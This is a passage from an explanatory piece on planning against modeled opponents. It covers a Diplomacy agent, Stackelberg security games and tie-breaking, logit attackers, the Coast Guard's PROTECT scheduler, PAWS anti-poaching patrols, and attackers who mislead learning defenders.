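Even a representative model of human play can become outdated once people play against the agent. After playing Diplodocus, Zijlstra began to give up his home centers more readily when under attack and to push for areas that are easier to defend, such as Scandinavia. He says this helped him match its results for a long time in one tournament. A human model trained on older games would underestimate how often he now makes these moves. Retraining the model on newer games would create the same feedback loop as retraining the forecasters, because those games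 reflect the agent's influence.

People may also treat an AI differently if they can identify it. Bakhtin and colleagues concealed which player was the agent, partly because the six people at a table might otherwise have teamed up to eliminate it. Players have to decide whom to attack first, and the AI is an obvious target they can agree on without talking. Games recorded before any AI took part can't show how often people would do this. Designers also usually can't conceal that a car or a household robot is an AI.

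## Security patrols planned against modeled attackers

Security agencies use software to plan patrols against people who will study those patrols and look for gaps. Researchers treat this as a Stackelberg (leader–follower) game, in which the defender commits to a patrol plan first. The plan is usually a set of probabilities, so an attacker who watches long enough can learn how often the patrol visits a site, but not where it will be on a given day.

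Even if the defender commits to a strategy, the result can be ambiguous when the attacker has several equally good responses. Suppose a patrol covers one of two sites each day, choosing site 1 with probability c. If the patrol is at the site under attack, the attacker gains nothing and the defender loses nothing.

| | Chance that the patrol is elsewhere | Attacker's gain if uncaught | Defender's loss if the attacker is uncaught |
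|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on site 1 | 1 − c | 2 | 1 |
| Attack on site 2 | c | 1 | 6 |

The attacker expects 2(1 − c) from site 1 and c from site 2, which are equal at c = 2/3. There, the defender expects to lose 0.33 if the attacker chooses site 1 and 4 if site 2.

The optimistic convention (strong Stackelberg equilibrium) assumes that an indifferent attacker does what is best for the defender, while the pessimistic convention (weak Stackelberg equilibrium) assumes the attacker does what is worst. Under the pessimistic convention, this game has no best plan. The loss is 0.34 at c = 0.66 and 0.334 at c = 0.666, and it approaches one third as c rises toward 2/3, but at exactly 2/3 it jumps to 4. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that researchers adopted the optimistic convention mainly because a pessimistic solution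 may not exist.

The defender's entire gain from committing in this game comes from the tie. If both sides chose at the same time, then in the only equilibrium the patrol would still cover site 1 two thirds of the time, but the attacker would pick site 2 one time in seven and the average loss would be 0.86.

The defender can break the tie by protecting site 1 slightly less, which is the usual defense of the optimistic convention. At c = 0.66, the attacker expects 0.68 from site 1 and 0.66 from site 2, so a perfect optimizer attacks site 1. But the margin is only 0.02. If site 2 is actually worth 1.04 to the attacker, it becomes the better target, and the defender's expected loss is 3.96.

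### When no small change breaks the tie

Ties are common in security games because a good plan doesn't waste protection on a site that attackers already avoid, so it tends to leave several sites equally attractive to them. Guo and colleagues show that the defender sometimes can't break such a tie in the direction it wants, because one patrol route covers several sites together. In one example, a single patrol protects either sites 1, 2 and 3 or site 4.

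| Site | Attacker's payoff if the attack succeeds / fails | Defender's payoff if the attack succeeds / fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 2 / −2 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 | 3 / −3 | −2 / 2 |
| 4 | 4 / −8 | −3 / 30 |

If the patrol takes each route half of the time, the attacker expects 0 from each of the first three sites and −2 from site 4. Under the optimistic convention, the attacker chooses site 2, and the defender expects a payoff of 50. But the most attractive site becomes site 3 if the patrol visits the first three sites slightly less often, and site 1 if it visits them slightly more often. No plan makes site 2 the attacker's only best choice, and the defender ends up with about 0 instead of 50.

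Guo and colleagues propose planning only for attacks on sites that some patrol plan can make the attacker's unique best choice. Here the patrol should cover the first three sites just over 9/14 of the time. The attacker then strictly prefers site 4, and the defender gets about 8.8.

The problem disappears if a patrol can skip any site on its route, provided that the plan gives the intended target some protection. It can still arise for air marshals assigned to a series of connecting flights, because they can't skip one in the middle. In ten sets of 50 random games with three or five patrol units, the optimistic solution overestimated what the defender could obtain in 18 to 38 percent of games. In 4 to 14 percent, a different plan would have guaranteed the defender more.

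### Attackers who make mistakes

A logit attacker chooses almost evenly between two sites when their expected payoffs differ only slightly. With λ = 1, the attacker in the two-site game responds to c = 0.66 by choosing site 2 almost half of the time, which raises the average loss from 0.34 to 2.13. The best plan against this attacker covers site 1 only 11 percent of the time. The table compares plans built on different assumptions.

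| Assumed attacker | Time spent at site 1 | Loss if the assumption is right | Loss if λ is really 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 11% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| λ = 3 | 35% | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| λ = 10 | 52% | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| Perfect optimizer | 66% | 0.34 | 2.13 |
| No assumption | 14% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The plan in the last row is the maximin plan, which minimizes the largest loss the attacker could cause. It covers site 1 for one seventh of the time and loses 0.86 whichever site the attacker chooses. Knowing that λ is 1 reduces that loss by less than 0.01. Planning against a more consistent attacker reduces the loss more if the model is right, but increases it more if the model is wrong.

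A single logit attacker makes tie-breaking conventions unnecessary. The attack probabilities change smoothly with c, so every plan has exactly one expected loss. Finding the best plan can still be difficult, because the loss may have several local minima and a program may stop at the wrong one. Černý's *Commitment and Coordination in Boundedly Rational Interactions* develops algorithms with bounded error for this problem in general games.

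### Patrol boats in Boston

The first deployed systems assumed perfectly rational attackers. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes ARMOR, which began scheduling checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007, and IRIS, which began assigning air marshals to flights in 2009. According to Guo and colleagues, both systems use the optimistic convention.

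PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began using in Boston in April 2011, was the first patrol scheduler to plan against a logit attacker. The Coast Guard wanted it because people who schedule patrols by hand fall into patterns that an observer can exploit. The software divides the port into nine areas and draws random schedules that specify when a boat leaves, which areas it visits and what it does in each. An earlier design scheduled visits to individual targets, but this looked like micromanaging the boat crews.

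An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) explain in *PROTECT* how they set λ. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose almost at random, while one with λ = 4 concentrated on a single target. Coast Guard experts advised considering a broad range, so the researchers chose λ = 1.5, the assumed value that gave the best average result against attackers with λ from 0.5 to 4. Because the attacker's payoffs ranged from −5 to 10, λ = 1.5 describes a far more consistent attacker there than in the two-site game.

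They also assumed, for simplicity, that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so planning for a perfect attacker produces the maximin plan. In simulations, PROTECT's plan did better than the maximin plan throughout the range of λ they considered reasonable. When crews failed to follow the planned probabilities exactly, it did better at every λ tested. The maximin plan leaves many targets equally exposed, so any slip is likely to weaken one of them, while PROTECT's plan typically has only one weakest target. However, the simulated attackers all followed the logit rule, so these tests show that the plan tolerates a wrong λ but don't show that real attackers follow that rule.

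The evidence from the harbor is more about the patrols than the attackers. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the most valuable targets didn't consistently get the most visits. Both problems disappeared after the Coast Guard began using it. Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model* reports that the Coast Guard exceeded its required number of visits without adding crews or boat hours. A team playing the role of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported more illicit activity than before. But the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. Nobody could compare the model's predictions with actual terrorist attacks on the port.

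Coast Guard staff also needed an explanation of the randomness. They asked whether the program was broken after a 60-day test had no patrols starting at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. But 60 random draws from 24 hours miss about two of the hours on average.

The Coast Guard extended PROTECT to New York in 2012. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013) reports that deployment began in Los Angeles and Long Beach in February 2013 and that the Coast Guard hoped to use the system nationally.

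### Poachers and ranger patrols

Poaching is common enough for planners to learn from real attacks. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, predicts where poachers will set snares and plans ranger patrols accordingly. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes its first field test, in which rangers in Uganda visited two rarely patrolled areas that the model had rated as risky. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 percent of earlier months. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports a later test in Cambodia in which rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in a month.

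These tests are good evidence that the model can identify places where poachers are already active. They are weaker evidence of how poachers will respond once patrols move, and a leader–follower plan depends on that response. *AI for Social Impact* lists the interaction between the prediction model and the game model as something to improve.

PAWS reached more parks through SMART, a program that rangers use to record patrols. WCS's *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation* announced a test version of predictive patrol planning in SMART 7. SMART is now merging with EarthRanger, the other leading platform for managing protected areas, and Fortune (2026) described the combined system as rolling out gradually. Parks can use these platforms only to record patrols and wildlife, so the number of users doesn't show how many parks plan against modeled poachers.

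Newer research tries to limit the damage from a wrong model. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) predicts snares with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, using inputs that include the previous month's patrols. On real poaching data, its mean squared error was 23.46, a modest improvement on 24.40 for linear regression. The planner then assumes that the true distribution of snares lies within a set distance of the prediction, and chooses the random patrol plan that performs best under the worst distribution in that range.

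The width of that margin can matter more than the accuracy of the prediction. Suppose a model for the two-site game predicts that 90 percent of this month's attacks will be at site 1. If the planner treats this figure as exact, the best plan is to cover site 1 every day, for an expected loss of 0.60. If the true share could be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent, the best worst-case plan is the maximin plan, which covers site 1 only one day in seven. This lowers the worst possible loss from 0.90 to 0.86, but raises the loss in the predicted case from 0.60 to 0.86. However, poachers who notice that site 1 is covered every day will move to site 2.

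### Attackers who imitate someone else

A planner that learns from attacks gives attackers a reason to mislead it. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) study a defender who tries different plans, observes the attacker's responses, and infers how much the attacker values each site.

In the two-site game, the attacker could switch to site 2 whenever the patrol leaves it uncovered more than one day in seven. An attacker would behave this way if they valued site 2 six times as much as site 1, as the defender does. The defender would respond by moving most patrols to site 2, and the attacker could then attack site 1.

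A perfect optimizer can also gain by seeming careless. If it imitates a logit attacker with λ = 1, the defender again moves most patrols to site 2, and the attacker benefits even while it keeps making deliberate mistakes.

| Attacker's behavior | Time patrol spends at site 1 | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest best response | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pretending to value site 2 six times as much as site 1 | 14% | 1.71 | 0.86 |
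| Pretending to have λ = 1 | 11% | 1.52 | 0.85 |

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker who can imitate any set of payoffs can always do as well as possible by steering the defender to a maximin plan. The defender gains nothing from learning, since it could have computed that plan without observing any attacks. Their analysis leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning, and assumes that the attacker keeps imitating the same payoffs afterward.

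The defender can exploit the impostor's need to act like the type it imitates. Someone who really valued site 2 six times as much would be indifferent at c = 1/7 and would strictly prefer site 2 at c = 0.15. If the defender uses 0.15, the impostor must either attack site 2, for an expected gain of only 0.15, or give up the pretense. But a special response to one suspicious type isn't enough, because the impostor could instead pretend to value site 2 only 5.9 times as much.

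Gan and colleagues therefore have the defender commit in advance to a policy that specifies a plan for each type of attacker the defender might infer. For a finite list of types, their efficient algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case ratio between the defender's payoff and what that payoff would have been had the attacker been honest. Under this policy, no attacker gains by imitating another type on the list.

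For unlimited or unknown attacker types, one suggested rule borrows from the logit response. The defender randomly chooses which of the attacker's tied options to make slightly more attractive, favoring those that are better for the defender. In the two-site game, an attacker pretending to value site 2 six times as much would have to attack site 2 half the time. The attacker's gain falls from 1.71 to 0.93, which is still more than it would gain by being honest.

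In the simulations, a defender who ignored manipulation lost little unless the attacker could imitate someone whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, in which case the loss was large. The optimal policy sometimes recovered nearly all of that loss, and the logit rule usually recovered part of it.

PROTECT avoided this kind of deception because it took its payoffs from risk analysts and its range of λ partly from experts, so attackers had no learning process to mislead. Wildlife patrols do learn from attacks, but a poacher who is one of hundreds may have less reason to deceive them. That poacher would lose the catch by setting snares in a poor location, would barely change the model, and would share any benefit with all the others. An organized group could share both the losses and the benefit.

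### Attackers who respond to one another

With several attackers, a plan can have more than one consistent response even if they all follow the logit rule. Suppose many poachers choose between the two sites with λ = 1, and those who go to the same place share transport and lookouts. This adds 3 times the share of poachers at a site to the payoff of going there. If x is the share who choose site 1, then

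x = σ(2 − 3c + 3(2x − 1))

where σ is the logistic function. As with the bank's depositors, a commitment alone no longer determines what people do.

At c = 0.6, there are two stable solutions. In one, 95 percent of poachers go to site 1 and the defender loses 0.57 per attack. In the other, only 10 percent do, and the defender loses 3.28. The patrol plan, payoffs and λ are the same in both, so the defender again has to assume a favorable or unfavorable outcome. A rumor about where others are going or the poachers' habits from the previous season could decide which outcome occurs.

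The defender can remove the unfavorable solution by patrolling site 1 less, which makes it more attractive to poachers. When coverage of site 1 is below about 53 percent, the only solution has nearly all poachers going there. At 52 percent coverage, the loss is 0.58 per attack. An optimistic planner would choose about 60 percent to reduce the loss by another 0.01, but would risk a loss of 3.28 under the unfavorable solution.
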